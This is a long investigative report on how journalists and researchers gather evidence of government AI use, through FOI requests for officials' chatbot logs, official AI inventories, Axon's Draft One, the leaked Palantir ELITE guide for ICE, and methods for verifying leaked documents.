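Officials' chats with AI generally count as records if they were for work. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that British law covers prompts as well as answers, and that an authority must search any AI tool that keeps past conversations. An authority can't withhold an answer just because the chatbot got it wrong. The Washington Secretary of State advises in *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records* (2024) that state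 officials who do government business on a personal AI account are also creating public records.

No American court had published a decision on public access to officials' chats with AI by September 2026, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026). Its author, Steve Zansberg, expects judges to apply the same two-step test they used for email and chat rooms. They would first ask whether the chat is a public record, and then whether the government has shown that an exemption covers it.

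The common exemptions protect trade secrets, police methods, national security and internal deliberation. The trade-secrets exemption matters most when the request is for a developer's manuals or pricing, and the deliberation exemption when it is for officials' chats with AI. The US housing department cited deliberation when it refused to give Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, the prompts and answers behind some of the department's policies. DOGE refused a similar request, although plaintiffs in the humanities-grants case got the same kind of record from its staff through discovery. The city of Colorado Springs cited deliberation and a second exemption when a television station asked for the mayor's chats. The Texas transport department, however, released many employee conversations with ChatGPT.

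The deliberation exemption is meant to let officials give each other frank advice before a decision. That is a weak reason to withhold a chatbot's answers, because frank advice carries no career risk for a chatbot. It is a better reason to withhold some prompts, since an official's questions can reveal options the government was still considering. An agency could often redact the sensitive prompts and release the rest.

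American and British agencies normally have twenty working days to reply, but large requests often take far longer. In Britain, a requester can appeal to the ICO and then to a tribunal. In 2026 the tribunal overturned an authority's decision to refuse a request as "vexatious", according to Irwin Mitchell's *Key FOI developments from 2025* (2026). In the United States, the last resort is a lawsuit, such as the one over records on ICE's Elite app.

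### Which records show use

A contract released under FOI supports the same conclusions about use as one found in a procurement database. To show that somebody used a system, a requester has to ask for records that would exist only if somebody had used it.

Prompts and answers are the best evidence among these records, especially when the requester can compare them with the document the official later sent or published. An audit log records who opened a tool and when, so it is evidence of use, but it usually leaves out the content. A usage dashboard gives managers totals, such as weekly active users, and can supply the denominator that a collection of chats lacks. Emails about errors are valuable because they indicate that somebody read the output closely enough to object, and the replies may show what the office did about it. Training slides are weaker evidence because they show only what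 managers told staff to do.

Many freedom-of-information requests don't ask for records of actual use. Law Street Media's *Over 100 FOIA Requests to Federal Agencies* describes a law firm's request for the handbooks, directives, memos and standard procedures on Elsa, an AI tool at the US Food and Drug Administration. Those documents would set out the rules for Elsa, but they might not show whether any reviewer had used it on a drug application.

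### Peter Kyle's ChatGPT questions

In January 2025, *New Scientist* magazine asked the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for the full ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, the minister who ran the department. Kyle had said publicly that he used ChatGPT in his job, and the request cited an article about this.

The department refused on 11 February. DSIT's *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) explains that the account mixed official chats with personal ones, and that the law covered only the official ones. Converting the exported data file into readable form and separating the two would exceed the limit for a central government department of £600, or 24 hours of work. But the department also suggested a request that would succeed, for a plain text copy of the prompts and responses that Kyle had made as secretary of state. Staff could take those from a more readable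 file in the same export.

The magazine sent a new request the same day using almost exactly that wording, and DSIT released the chats on 11 March. Both replies came on the twentieth working day, the last day the law allows.

DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains seven prompts with their answers. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience, and which of them had the most listeners. He asked twice what digital inclusion meant, and wanted simple explanations of antimatter and "quantum". The question closest to policy was why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI. ChatGPT gave ten reasons, including cost, lack of skills and a shortage of government support, and suggested some remedies.

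The release proves that Kyle used ChatGPT for work, but it doesn't show how often. City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* reported that he had been making "regular use" of it. That may be true, but the seven prompts are undated and could all come from one afternoon. The data file that DSIT declined to process contained metadata about his use, probably including dates. The magazine got the chats by accepting the narrower wording, but lost its best chance of finding out when he had them. The public also doesn't know how many prompts DSIT classed as personal, or how it decided borderline cases.

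The file does not show that Kyle relied on the answers. A researcher could test this by comparing ChatGPT's ten reasons with his later speeches on AI adoption, or by checking whether he appeared on any of the suggested podcasts. Even a match would be weak evidence, because almost any briefing on the subject would give the same reasons.

One expert told *New Scientist* that the release could set a precedent across government, but it did not do so right away, even within the same department. DSIT refused a request in late March 2025 for its employees' chats with AI, according to its *Records of interactions with ChatGPT* (2025). A second DSIT notice shows that it also refused a request on 1 April for the chats of government ministers in general. Both requests were much broader than the one for Kyle's prompts. Requesters probably have a better chance of getting chats from a British department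 if they ask for one named official's chats, over a short period and in plain text.

### The city logs from Washington State

In *ChatGPT chat history (Kent Police Department)*, a records request made a few months after ChatGPT's release, Rose Terse asked a Washington police department for its chats from March 2023 onward. Nate Sanford, a reporter for the public broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX, later asked nearly a dozen Washington cities for two years of employees' ChatGPT logs. He received thousands of pages, mostly from Bellingham and Everett, which answered fastest and most fully. Sanford (2025), in *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, found that nearly every department in the two cities had used ChatGPT.

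In most of the chats, staff did routine work such as debugging code, formatting spreadsheets or softening the tone of an email. Everett had bought ChatGPT subscriptions for only four employees. Others used the free version, so a search of purchase records would have missed them.

Sanford's most useful step was to compare the chats with what the cities sent out. In a letter from Bellingham's mayor supporting a grant for the Lummi Nation, about half the sentences fully or partly matched ChatGPT's text. A letter from Everett's mayor urging a congressman to back a bill on police drones came entirely from ChatGPT, after a three-sentence prompt. The comparison also ruled out some apparent cases of reliance. An Everett employee had ChatGPT write a speech for the mayor, but video showed that the speech the mayor gave was only vaguely similar.

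A second article, *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* (Sanford, 2025), describes an email sent to a resident who had complained about unploughed snow. A city employee had pasted her complaint into ChatGPT and added four words to its reply. In Everett, an employee used ChatGPT to write large parts of an application for $7 million in federal housing money, as well as letters of support for local leaders and organisations to sign. The application included 23 such letters, almost all identical to ChatGPT's versions. ChatGPT also wrote part of Bellingham's draft AI policy, and seven of the policy's ten guiding principles appeared to be partly copied.

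The logs also show people catching mistakes. ChatGPT invented passenger figures for Bellingham's airport and cited a state law that doesn't exist. When an Everett employee asked it to summarise 29 public comments on the city's development plan, it reported significant concern about rapid growth. The employee replied that the comments seemed mostly to support more housing. Everett's council later approved a plan containing long passages from ChatGPT, and Sanford found no apparent factual errors in the published version. This is some evidence that human review worked, although the logs record only the corrections that employees typed into the chat.

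The release also had gaps. It included no chats from elected officials, although Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, told Sanford that she had used ChatGPT and Claude for work. She had not been logged in, so the chats were not saved. Some of the released chats end with the employee asking ChatGPT how to export their history, probably because they had just heard about the request, which suggests that employees collected their own records. Sanford doesn't report that anyone deleted chats before handing them over, but a requester can't easily rule it out.

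### A contract requirement, traced to its prompt

A follow-up in January 2026 shows how much can be learned from a log when the final document is also public. Bellingham needed new software for its utility bills, and after demonstrations in February 2025 the employees involved preferred a company called VertexOne, but state law still required a competitive tender. KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026) reports that the employee running the project asked ChatGPT for requirements that would favour VertexOne over a rival, Origin SmartCity. The employee later asked it to tailor a requirement to exclude Origin "without explicitly saying so".

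ChatGPT wrote the requested rule against software that relied on another company's platform, and the rule went into the tender word for word. At least 16 of the 350 requirements matched ChatGPT's text exactly. Thirteen companies applied. VertexOne won the five-year, $2.7 million contract, though its bid was about $1 million higher than that of the runner-up, Origin.

The employee used ChatGPT to write some of the requirements, but as KNKX acknowledges, it is much less certain that those requirements decided the winner. Staff had preferred VertexOne before anyone drafted the tender, and every member of the selection committee gave it full marks on every criterion except cost, so it might have won under neutral rules too. The city opened an independent investigation, and Lund asked people to reserve judgment, saying the messages did not show the full context.

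The tender alone would have revealed almost none of this, since a requirement about third-party platforms looks like an ordinary technical preference. A procurement lawyer told KNKX that whistleblowers usually expose such cases. Sanford told NWPB (2026) that this one probably could not have been detected without public records.

### Later requests

Reporters elsewhere have copied the method. Chattanooga, Tennessee, released chats showing that its AI policy, like Bellingham's, was partly AI-generated, according to Cascade PBS's *Stories on city employees’ AI use in WA leads to impact nationwide*. CSDA's *Public Records Act Meets AI* (2026) reports that a California city received a request for "generative AI records" and advises local agencies in the state to prepare for more. A disclosure log at the Australian Department of Health lists a request for its top official's AI chats from February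 to April 2026.

The largest recent attempt to obtain officials' AI chats suggests that full releases are rare. In autumn 2026 the reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 requests to more than 120 local governments, asking for chats in which officials had worked on laws. His Transformer article *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) reports that some governments refused, many were still searching, and a handful sent screenshots of a few chats. Only Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, released his whole history, which had 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026, or nearly two a day.

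In December 2025 Spell gave ChatGPT another county's proposed rules for data centres and told it to rewrite them for Kingsland. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute, and the council passed an ordinance based on it less than three months later. ChatGPT also wrote an anti-discrimination policy from one prompt, which passed four days later with only the contact details changed, according to AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026).

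Spell told Hsieh that every ordinance gets human review, and that the city will use ChatGPT's text as written if it needs no editing. AI Governance Institute contrasts this claim with sessions that lasted three minutes or less. But chat length is poor evidence about review, because an official can read a draft carefully after closing the window. The unchanged text is better evidence because it shows that any review led to no edits, which could mean that the draft was good or that nobody checked it closely.

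Researchers have begun to compile such releases. *GovChat* contains 3,216 chat threads from 15 state and local jurisdictions in five states, all obtained through records requests. About 20 percent of the threads concern policy analysis, 16 percent contracting and 10 percent public outreach. The researchers found errors in 19 percent of the chatbots' legal citations.

This collection includes correct citations as well as invented ones, so it can be used to calculate an error rate, unlike Charlotin's database of invented citations in court. But it covers only governments that released their chats. The shares by topic are less reliable, because a few heavy users can dominate a collection of this size. Spell's account alone has more than half as many sessions as *GovChat* has threads.

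### Draft One and the missing drafts

All these comparisons were possible only because the chat had survived. With Draft One, a product from the police-equipment company Axon, it doesn't. An officer uploads the audio from a body camera, and the software uses a variant of ChatGPT to write a police report. The officer is supposed to correct the draft and then export it to the department's records system.

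The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published an investigation of Axon's Draft One in July 2025. It obtained police reports, emails, contracts, policies and software settings from departments that used the product, and read Axon's manuals. EFF concluded that it was often impossible to tell which parts of a report came from the AI and which from the officer, mainly because the software doesn't keep the original draft. beSpacific's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* summarises Ars Technica's coverage of the findings.

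FOI law gives people a right to existing records and does not generally require an agency to create new ones. Axon designed Draft One not to keep the original text it generates, so any police department that receives a request for that text can truthfully answer that it has none. Because the department is not claiming an exemption, the requester has little to appeal.

The missing draft matters most when a report is wrong. Suppose a report states that a driver reached for the glovebox, but the video does not show this. A defence lawyer could use the draft to find out whether the software invented the detail and the officer missed it, or the officer added it. Without it, an officer can blame the software and nobody can check whether that is true.

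Axon promotes the product's audit log as the main transparency measure. EFF obtained example logs and found that they revealed little about how officers used the tool. A log entry showing that an officer generated a draft still supports the claim that the tool was used, but measuring how much officers correct the drafts requires both the AI draft and the edited version.

An Axon product manager has also said publicly that the company deliberately doesn't store the drafts, because it doesn't want to create more disclosure problems for police and prosecutors. This concern has some merit, since departments don't normally keep officers' own rough drafts either, and a defence lawyer could make a harmless correction look sinister. But an officer can explain a rough draft in court and software can't, so the software's draft is the only direct evidence of what it contributed.

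Prosecutors may need the drafts as well. EFF reported that the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, decided not to accept police narratives written with AI. Such a rule is hard to enforce if nobody can recognise the AI's text. A California law in force since January 2026 requires police to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report. Where a law like this applies, the draft should still exist when someone requests it, though police reports are often exempt from disclosure.

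### Lists that governments publish unasked

The United States has the largest official inventory of government AI. Federal agencies must publish their AI uses every year, and listed more than 2,000 for 2024 and more than 3,000 for 2025. Atkinson and O'Bryan point out that the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national-security uses are exempt. Outsiders would especially like to know more about these areas.

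The totals are a poor measure of how much agencies use AI. An entry may describe a pilot, a planned system or a retired one. A chatbot for a hundred thousand employees and a model that three scientists use to count fish can each be a single entry. Better reporting by agencies could also explain part of the rise of about half in a year. An entry for a system in operation normally supports a claim of "made available", but it helps support "used" only if the agency describes actual use.

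Auditors have found official AI inventories unreliable. GAO reported in December 2023 that 15 of the 20 agencies with inventories had incomplete or inaccurate ones. Its 2026 review of AI purchases also found a recent system missing from the public inventory.

The UK publishes fewer but longer entries, under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat* describes a chatbot that answers questions about government services, such as how to apply for a tax reference number. According to the record, the chatbot should draw only on the government's own website, staff filter out pages likely to contain personal data, and Amazon's cloud service hosts the language model. The record gives much more design detail than a typical American entry, but it covers only how the chatbot should behave. Checking whether its answers stick to the website would require its logs. Publication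 has also been slow, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found in 2025 that departments and other bodies had published only 33 records by that January.

Australia asks each agency for a general statement about its use of AI instead of a list of systems. For *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026), Pan, Gong and colleagues searched the websites of 173 agencies for these statements in November 2025, excluding defence and intelligence bodies. They found 101 statements and could not identify one for the other 72 agencies (42 percent). The number of agencies without a statement may be slightly lower, because they counted only pages with a title close to "AI Transparency Statement".

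The statements are short, with a median of 498 words, and cover rules more than use. All 101 mention compliance with regulations, 91 percent mention how the agency uses AI in at least general terms, and only 74 percent discuss effects on the public. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software, is among the most commonly named products, but readers can learn little from the name about what staff do with it.

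Many agencies also leave out systems that follow fixed rules. The tax office, for example, doesn't count rules-based analytics as AI. This follows the official definition, but Pan and colleagues note that a rule can come from a statistical model and carry over that model's flaws. A statement limited to AI would probably also have left out simpler systems such as Robodebt, which worked largely by averaging people's annual income. That scheme unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of Australian welfare recipients.

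Agencies that deal with vulnerable people tend to emphasise what they don't use AI for. Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits, states that it does not use AI to process claims and that a human makes the final decisions. Pan and colleagues found that such statements generally lack detail on how human review works, such as how often staff overrule the system.

### Using releases and inventories together

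A gap like that can prompt a request. Somebody could ask Services Australia for its instructions to reviewers and any figures on how often reviewers depart from a system's output. An inventory entry also gives the requester the exact name of a system and the office responsible for it, which makes it harder for the agency to call the request too vague. If the agency then finds no logs for a system that it lists as operating, either the entry is wrong, the search was poor, or nobody kept the logs.

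Leaks and released records can also be used to check inventories. The leaked email about Mobile Fortify made the app public seven months before the government's inventory named the supplier. Released chat logs can show the use of a tool that no inventory would list because an employee opened a free account. The Kingsland logs came from such an account, and the city had no written AI policy.

Freedom-of-information requests can also cover some bodies that are exempt from AI inventories. The US Defense Department, for example, has to answer FOIA requests, although it can withhold classified material. When neither source provides evidence, tests for AI-written text are a weaker alternative.

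An inventory entry and an email released under FOI may both come from the same official's description of a product, in which case their agreement does not confirm that description. A chat log is a better check on the entry, because it is a by-product of using the system rather than a description of it.

### Objections to releasing chats

Chat logs contain more private material than most government files. City employees in Washington asked ChatGPT how to support a colleague with ADHD, how to console somebody with a sick relative and how to decline a birthday party. They also pasted in residents' emails, information from an open police case and computer code for tracking homeless encampments. Officials blacked out some of this, but Sanford found sensitive personal details that did not meet the legal test for redaction. This is a good reason for officials to redact carefully and for reporters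 to withhold names, as he did for ordinary employees, but a weaker reason to withhold an entire log, because most of the chats are harmless and much of the sensitive material is easy to recognise.

Another worry is that officials will stop experimenting if any clumsy question can end up in the news. The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?* raises this about Kyle and notes that ministers' search histories have stayed private. It seems odd that a minister can look up "antimatter" in a search engine without the public finding out, but not in a chatbot. Embarrassing prompts do get attention. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT*, featured Spell's request to reword an email so that it would not sound "like we broke the law".

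There is little evidence on how strong this effect is. Lund reacted in the opposite way, telling Sanford that she now makes sure she is logged in. The more serious risk is probably that officials keep using AI but switch to tools or settings that leave no record. Clear retention rules would reduce that risk, and so would delaying the release of exploratory chats that led to no decision.

Answering requests is a burden on agencies, and the ICO reports that many authorities received more of them in 2025, possibly because people now write them with AI. Such requests can be long and repetitive, and sometimes cite cases that don't exist. British authorities can refuse a request that costs too much or is too burdensome to answer. But the Kyle case shows that the cost can depend on the wording and file format, and to its credit, DSIT told the requester how to fix the request. Exporting an account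 is quick, and most of the work is checking the chats for personal and confidential material. This is easier if staff keep their private chats in a separate account.

The released chats also reflect what interests requesters. *New Scientist* asked about Kyle because he had talked about using ChatGPT. Sanford asked for ChatGPT logs, so his results show less about Claude, which Lund also used, or Copilot, which both cities were encouraging staff to adopt. Law firms and advocacy groups ask about the agencies they are fighting. A group at Stanford plans to reduce this problem by filing hundreds of requests at the state, federal and international levels, according to Cascade PBS, which would make the choice of agencies less dependent on the news. But agencies would still decide how to respond, and Hsieh's experience suggests that most would send little or nothing at first. A count of refusals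 and delays by type of agency would therefore be almost as useful as the chats.

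## Leaked manuals and how to check them

Agencies can often withhold user guides for police software because the exemptions for police methods and trade secrets may both cover them. Guides that do become public have usually been leaked. A guide is good evidence of what the software can do, where its data comes from, who is supposed to use it and what its makers warned users about.

A leaked manual doesn't show how often staff use a function or whether they heed the warnings. It may also be out of date, because developers keep changing their software. A manual alone doesn't even prove that a function was made available, since a company may write one for a trial version that the customer never switches on.

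### What the ELITE guide describes

Palantir, an American data-analysis company, built ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), the app that ICE agents described in the Oregon case over warrantless arrests. 404 Media's *ELITE* made the details public in January 2026, drawing on internal ICE material, procurement records and an ICE official's sworn testimony.

The main screen of Palantir's ELITE is a map showing people ICE might deport. Officers can narrow it with filters such as "Location", "Operations" and "Criminality", according to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*. Selecting a person opens a dossier with a photograph, date of birth, last known address and the number the government assigns to each immigrant. The address has a confidence score from 0 to 100, IBTimes UK reports.

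*All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump’s Abusive Removal Campaign* (Feng and Stanley, 2026) lists the three data sources named in the guide. Two are government agencies: the Department of Health and Human Services and the agency that handles immigration applications. The third is "CLEAR", which is probably a commercial database of personal records sold by Thomson Reuters. The guide also describes ELITE as "integrating new data sources", so its list may already be incomplete.

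The guide, as reported, names only HHS. The department runs Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, but it holds other personal records too. EFF took the news about ELITE as the first evidence that its warnings about Medicaid data had come true. EFF may well be right, because ICE had signed an agreement for access to the records of about 80 million Medicaid patients, but the presence of Medicaid addresses on the map is an inference from the guide and the agreement.

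### What an officer said under oath

On 2 December 2025, a deportation officer identified only as JB testified about ELITE in the Oregon case. 404 Media bought the transcript. JB compared the app to Google Maps and said ICE used it to see how densely people were clustered. Officers would go to "a more dense population" and skip a house with a single pin and perhaps a 10 percent chance that the person lived there.

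The guide gives a different purpose, "identifying and prioritizing high-value targets through advanced analytics". It also refers to "groups of pre-defined aliens specifically targeted by Leadership for action", as quoted in Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Repression as a service*. Both phrases suggest that ICE first decides whom it wants and then looks for an address. But JB described officers choosing a place because many possible targets seemed to live there. His testimony shows that the stated purpose is a poor guide to how his team worked, though not that anyone misused a function, since the same map can serve both purposes.

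Simple arithmetic helps explain why. JB said that his team of nine to twelve agents had a goal of eight arrests a day, given orally and "not in writing", according to The Daily Beast's *ICE Agents Bare Surveillance Tech Use in Deportation Frenzy*. If the confidence scores were true probabilities, the team could estimate how many of the mapped people lived at a location:

expected number of people = sum of the address scores ÷ 100

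In an invented example, an apartment complex has 40 pins, each with a score of 25, and a house has one pin with a score of 90. The expected number of these people living at each address is 10 at the complex and 0.9 at the house. A team that needs eight arrests will choose the complex, even though each of the 40 people probably doesn't live there. If every score were twice as high as it should be, the correct numbers would be 5 and 0.45, and the team would still choose the complex. Inaccurate scores might therefore have little effect on where officers go, but they would meet more people there whom they had no reason to look for.

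JB knew the scores were unreliable. "The app could say 100%, and it's wrong," he testified, as quoted in Techdirt's *ICE Officers Admit To Arrest Quotas During Court Testimony*. Not everyone on the map was necessarily deportable, either. The app showed people with an "immigration nexus", which another officer said could mean any past contact with immigration officials. That would include citizens who had once been immigrants.

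JB's account is direct evidence that officers relied on ELITE when choosing areas in general. The evidence is more mixed for the raid in Woodburn, the farming town where ICE arrested the lead plaintiff on 30 October 2025. IBTimes UK reports that ELITE had flagged the neighbourhood, and Truthout's account of the testimony also links the app to the choice of location. But according to Biometric Update's account of the judge's opinion, agents went to the apartment complex because of "intelligence" from ICE's Portland office. An officer then called the site "target rich" because several vehicles there had owners with a criminal or immigration nexus. The Portland office's intelligence may have come from ELITE, but that account doesn't establish this. The judge also found that officers targeted Woodburn because many farm workers lived there, which they could have known without an app.

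### What the contract and the official inventory add

According to IBTimes UK, Palantir has a $29.9 million contract, running from September 2025 through at least 2026, to develop and maintain ELITE. This is evidence that ICE bought the system. However, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, the ELITE entry in DHS's AI inventory, lists the system as operational from 7 June 2025, before the contract began, so ICE must have got the first version under an earlier arrangement.

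ELITE could fall under one of several contracts. Palantir has run ICE's case-management system since 2014, and Feng and Stanley date a separate $30 million deal for a set of tools called ImmigrationOS to April 2025. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) still lists ELITE's contractual status as missing from the public record. IBTimes UK concludes that Palantir has received about $60 million, but it reaches that figure by adding the values of the two contracts, which are not the amounts paid.

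The inventory entry confirms that Palantir is the vendor and that ICE has deployed the system. It describes a much narrower tool than the guide does. According to DHS, the AI consists of commercial language models that extract addresses from criminal records such as rap sheets and warrants. DHS presumed ELITE was "high-impact", a category with stricter safeguards, but then decided it wasn't. Its reasons were that the outputs are "limited to normalized address data", that officers check them, and that they are not a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people.

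Feng and Stanley conclude that the entry appears to understate ELITE's scope significantly. Their criticism is only partly fair, because the inventory covers AI, and a map with filters doesn't have to use any. The two documents could both be accurate if ELITE uses language models to read the addresses and ordinary software to display them. The entry is still inconsistent, because elsewhere it describes the outputs as "enriched leads" that officers share to coordinate operations. DHS's claim about decisions is also hard to reconcile with JB's testimony, unless few of the pins he looked at came from the language models. Nobody outside ICE and Palantir seems to know what share of the pins did.

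ICE and DHS generally don't answer journalists' questions about Palantir, according to 404 Media's *ICE Agents Have List of 20 Million People on Their iPhones*, so the inventory entry is the nearest thing to an official reply. But a senior ICE official said at a trade show that Palantir's systems effectively put a list of 20 million people on agency officials' phones, according to 404 Media, which spoke to four attendees. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that new staff could use ELITE before they had passed background checks, and that the government never published a legally required privacy assessment. This evidence supports "made available" but doesn't include a count of searches.

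Palantir replied, in a statement quoted by IBTimes UK, that it is "a data processor" with no active role in what clients do with their information. That may accurately describe who runs the searches, but Palantir also designed the map of likely addresses, which makes it easy to choose places by density.

### What the judge found, and what is still missing

Judge Kasubhai's opinion of 27 February 2026 repeats much of the testimony. He highlighted a statement that ELITE's leads were "generally speaking" not accurate, and warned that the data could point agents towards people in the country lawfully. His opinion makes the witnesses' account more credible, but it isn't a separate source for that account because he relied on the same witnesses.

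The judge's ruling is narrower than some coverage suggests. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, he held that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act. IBTimes UK instead reports that he found violations of the Constitution's Fourth and Fifth Amendments. His order bars ICE from making immigration arrests in Oregon without a warrant unless the agent first has good reason to think that the particular person would escape before a warrant arrived. It doesn't restrict ELITE, so ICE could comply and still choose neighbourhoods from the map.

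The later docket suggests that agents don't always follow written instructions. In January 2026 ICE's acting director sent agents a memo on how to handle warrantless arrests, and the government argued that this resolved the problem. On 2 November Kasubhai ruled that the government had "consistently failed" to follow his injunction, according to Habeas Dockets' *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. If a court order and a director's memo didn't reliably change what agents did, a sentence in a software guide is weak evidence of how they used the software.

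More evidence may exist. In September Kasubhai noted that the witnesses' testimony did not match the documents the government had handed over. He authorised depositions and written questions about documents and data missing from JB, including any attempts to recover them. He also ordered the government to produce, without redactions, papers it had withheld as sensitive to law enforcement. But a protective order covers confidential material in the case, so the plaintiffs' lawyers may learn how often the team used ELITE long before the public does, and the public may never learn it.

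Just Futures Law, an immigrant-rights group, filed a freedom-of-information lawsuit in 2026 that could fill other gaps. It seeks Palantir's contracts, the company's messages with ICE, ICE's data-sharing agreements with other agencies and DOGE, and training material for ImmigrationOS. The contracts might show how ICE first got ELITE, and the agreements might show whether Medicaid data feeds it. As 404 Media describes the request, it doesn't specifically ask for logs, so even if the group gets everything it requested, the records might reveal little about how ICE uses the software. A request for monthly search totals, or for any check of how often people lived at the addresses ELITE gave, would address that larger gap.

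| Claim about ELITE | Level or type | Evidence | Independent sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir supplies it to ICE | Bought | Inventory, procurement records | Several |
| The current contract is worth $29.9 million | Bought | Procurement records, as reported in the press | One |
| ICE officers could open it | Made available | Inventory, testimony | Several |
| It maps people and rates their addresses | Function | Guide, testimony | Two |
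| The dossier includes a photo and date of birth | Function | Guide | One |
| It receives data from HHS | Data source | Guide | One |
| Officers used it in Oregon | Used | Testimony from one set of hearings | One |
| Officers chose areas by density | Relied on | JB's testimony, which the judge's opinion draws on | One |
| How many searches officers ran | Used | None public | None |

Many more articles describe the guide than the table suggests, but EFF, Feng and Stanley, and IBTimes UK all take its contents from 404 Media. Their agreement is therefore not independent evidence of what the guide says.

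### Checking a leaked document

Checking a leaked manual naturally starts with its provenance, the record of who had the document and how it reached the public. 404 Media has said that it obtained the guide but has not named its source, so readers have to rely partly on the outlet's record. It had already published an internal Palantir page about the company's work for ICE in *This Is Palantir's Justification for Building ICE's Master Database*. A good record is a reason to trust the outlet, but even a careful newsroom can be fooled by a fake.

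A long manual is harder to fake consistently than a short memo because its menus, field names and cross-references all have to fit together. Checking these details against each other catches careless forgeries, but it won't catch a real manual in which someone has changed one paragraph.

Wording can also show where a quotation came from. Freedom of the Press Foundation quotes Palantir as warning that ELITE is "not for mass prioritization" of certain locations, and later calls this a warning label. The rest of the quoted sentence describes those locations in exactly the words of 404 Media's first article. A guide that 404 Media used for that article could hardly have quoted it, so the sentence probably comes from Palantir's response to the coverage. If so, it shows only how the company wants the public to see its product. A warning in the guide would have shown that Palantir had foreseen this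 use and told officers to avoid it.

The best way to check a leaked manual is to compare it with an independent record, particularly on details a forger could not easily have known. JB described a map with address probabilities about six weeks before 404 Media wrote about the guide, so he can't have taken it from the coverage. The inventory confirms the product's name, its maker and its focus on addresses. A mismatch is harder to interpret, since the official record may be the false one. In the Oregon case, JB's team wrote in its arrest records that the lead plaintiff had entered the country unlawfully, although she had come on a valid visa.

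Metadata, the hidden information in a file about who created it, when and with what software, can support a claimed date or author. But it can be wrong for innocent reasons, such as someone saving the file again, and anyone with basic technical skill can change it. Metadata that fits the claimed date or author is therefore weak support, though an impossible date is a serious problem.

A response from the subject of a leak is informative when it is specific. An outsider can test the claim "Page 12 is not ours" but not a complaint that the manual is "misleading". In its quoted statements, Palantir disputes what ELITE is for and who is responsible for its use but does not call the guide a forgery, which is modest evidence that the guide is genuine. Silence would be weaker evidence, because many companies refuse to comment on any leak.

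A document can pass most of these checks and still contain planted material. In 2017 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, showed that hackers had stolen a report from the American journalist David Satter and altered it before publishing it. The changes made ordinary reporting on Russia look like part of a foreign-funded campaign. Most of the text was genuine, which made the false parts more believable. Researchers could prove the alteration because Satter still had the original. Without an original, it is safest to rely only on the parts of a leak that other evidence confirms.

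### Publishing a retyped guide

In late January 2026, 404 Media published *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. The article contained a retyped text, which it called "a version" of the guide, instead of the original file. An accompanying image was credited as a reconstruction.

Retyping a leaked manual protects the source by removing most of the marks that could identify them. An organisation can give each employee a slightly different copy, with an extra space or a changed word, and then identify a leaker from the published file. A changed word survives retyping unless the editor also changes the wording. Screenshots may show a user's name, and many colour printers add tiny dots that encode the date and the printer's serial number.

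Other researchers can't examine the guide's metadata or layout, look for signs of editing, or tell whether an odd phrase is Palantir's or a typing mistake. They also can't be sure what 404 Media left out. Anyone citing the guide has to cite 404 Media's reading of it.

A newsroom that withholds a leaked manual to protect its source can still help others check it. It can let an independent expert inspect the original in private. It can also publish a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character, to prove later that it had the same file at the time. But if the agency gave each recipient a slightly different copy, it could compute the hash of every copy and find the one that leaked. The newsroom can prevent this by adding a long, secret random number to the file before computing the hash. It can reveal the number if it ever becomes safe to show the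 file.

### The GoLaxy papers

GoLaxy's internal documents could be checked against fewer independent records than the ELITE guide. GoLaxy is a Chinese company with ties to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. In August 2025, Brett Benson and Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University described 399 pages of the documents. The pages described a system that would follow political debate on social media, build profiles of individuals and use AI to write messages for realistic fake accounts. They also referred to work on Hong Kong and Taiwan, and to files on at least 117 members of the US Congress.

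GoLaxy told *The New York Times* that it had not built a network of fake accounts or a tool for psychological profiling, and had done no work on Hong Kong or elections. It said its products mainly used publicly available data. The newspaper also reported that the company began removing references to its national-security work from its website after reporters contacted it. The removals look bad, but a company facing hostile coverage might do the same even if the allegations were exaggerated.

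The denial is fairly specific, so outsiders could test it by finding the accounts. If a social media company traced a group of fake accounts to GoLaxy, and their messages matched campaigns in the papers, that would be strong evidence of use. Without such a match, the papers are good evidence that GoLaxy planned or offered these services, but weaker evidence that they worked as described, because the company has every reason to tell clients that its services work. Likewise, a file on a member of Congress is evidence that somebody collected information, but it doesn't show that anyone sent messages to that person or their voters.

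### Examining the software itself

Before publishing *China's Algorithms of Repression* in 2019, Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of an app that police used in Xinjiang, the region of western China where the authorities have detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The app connected officers to a central surveillance system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch hired Cure53, a security firm in Berlin, to reverse engineer the app, which means working back from the finished program to see how it operates.

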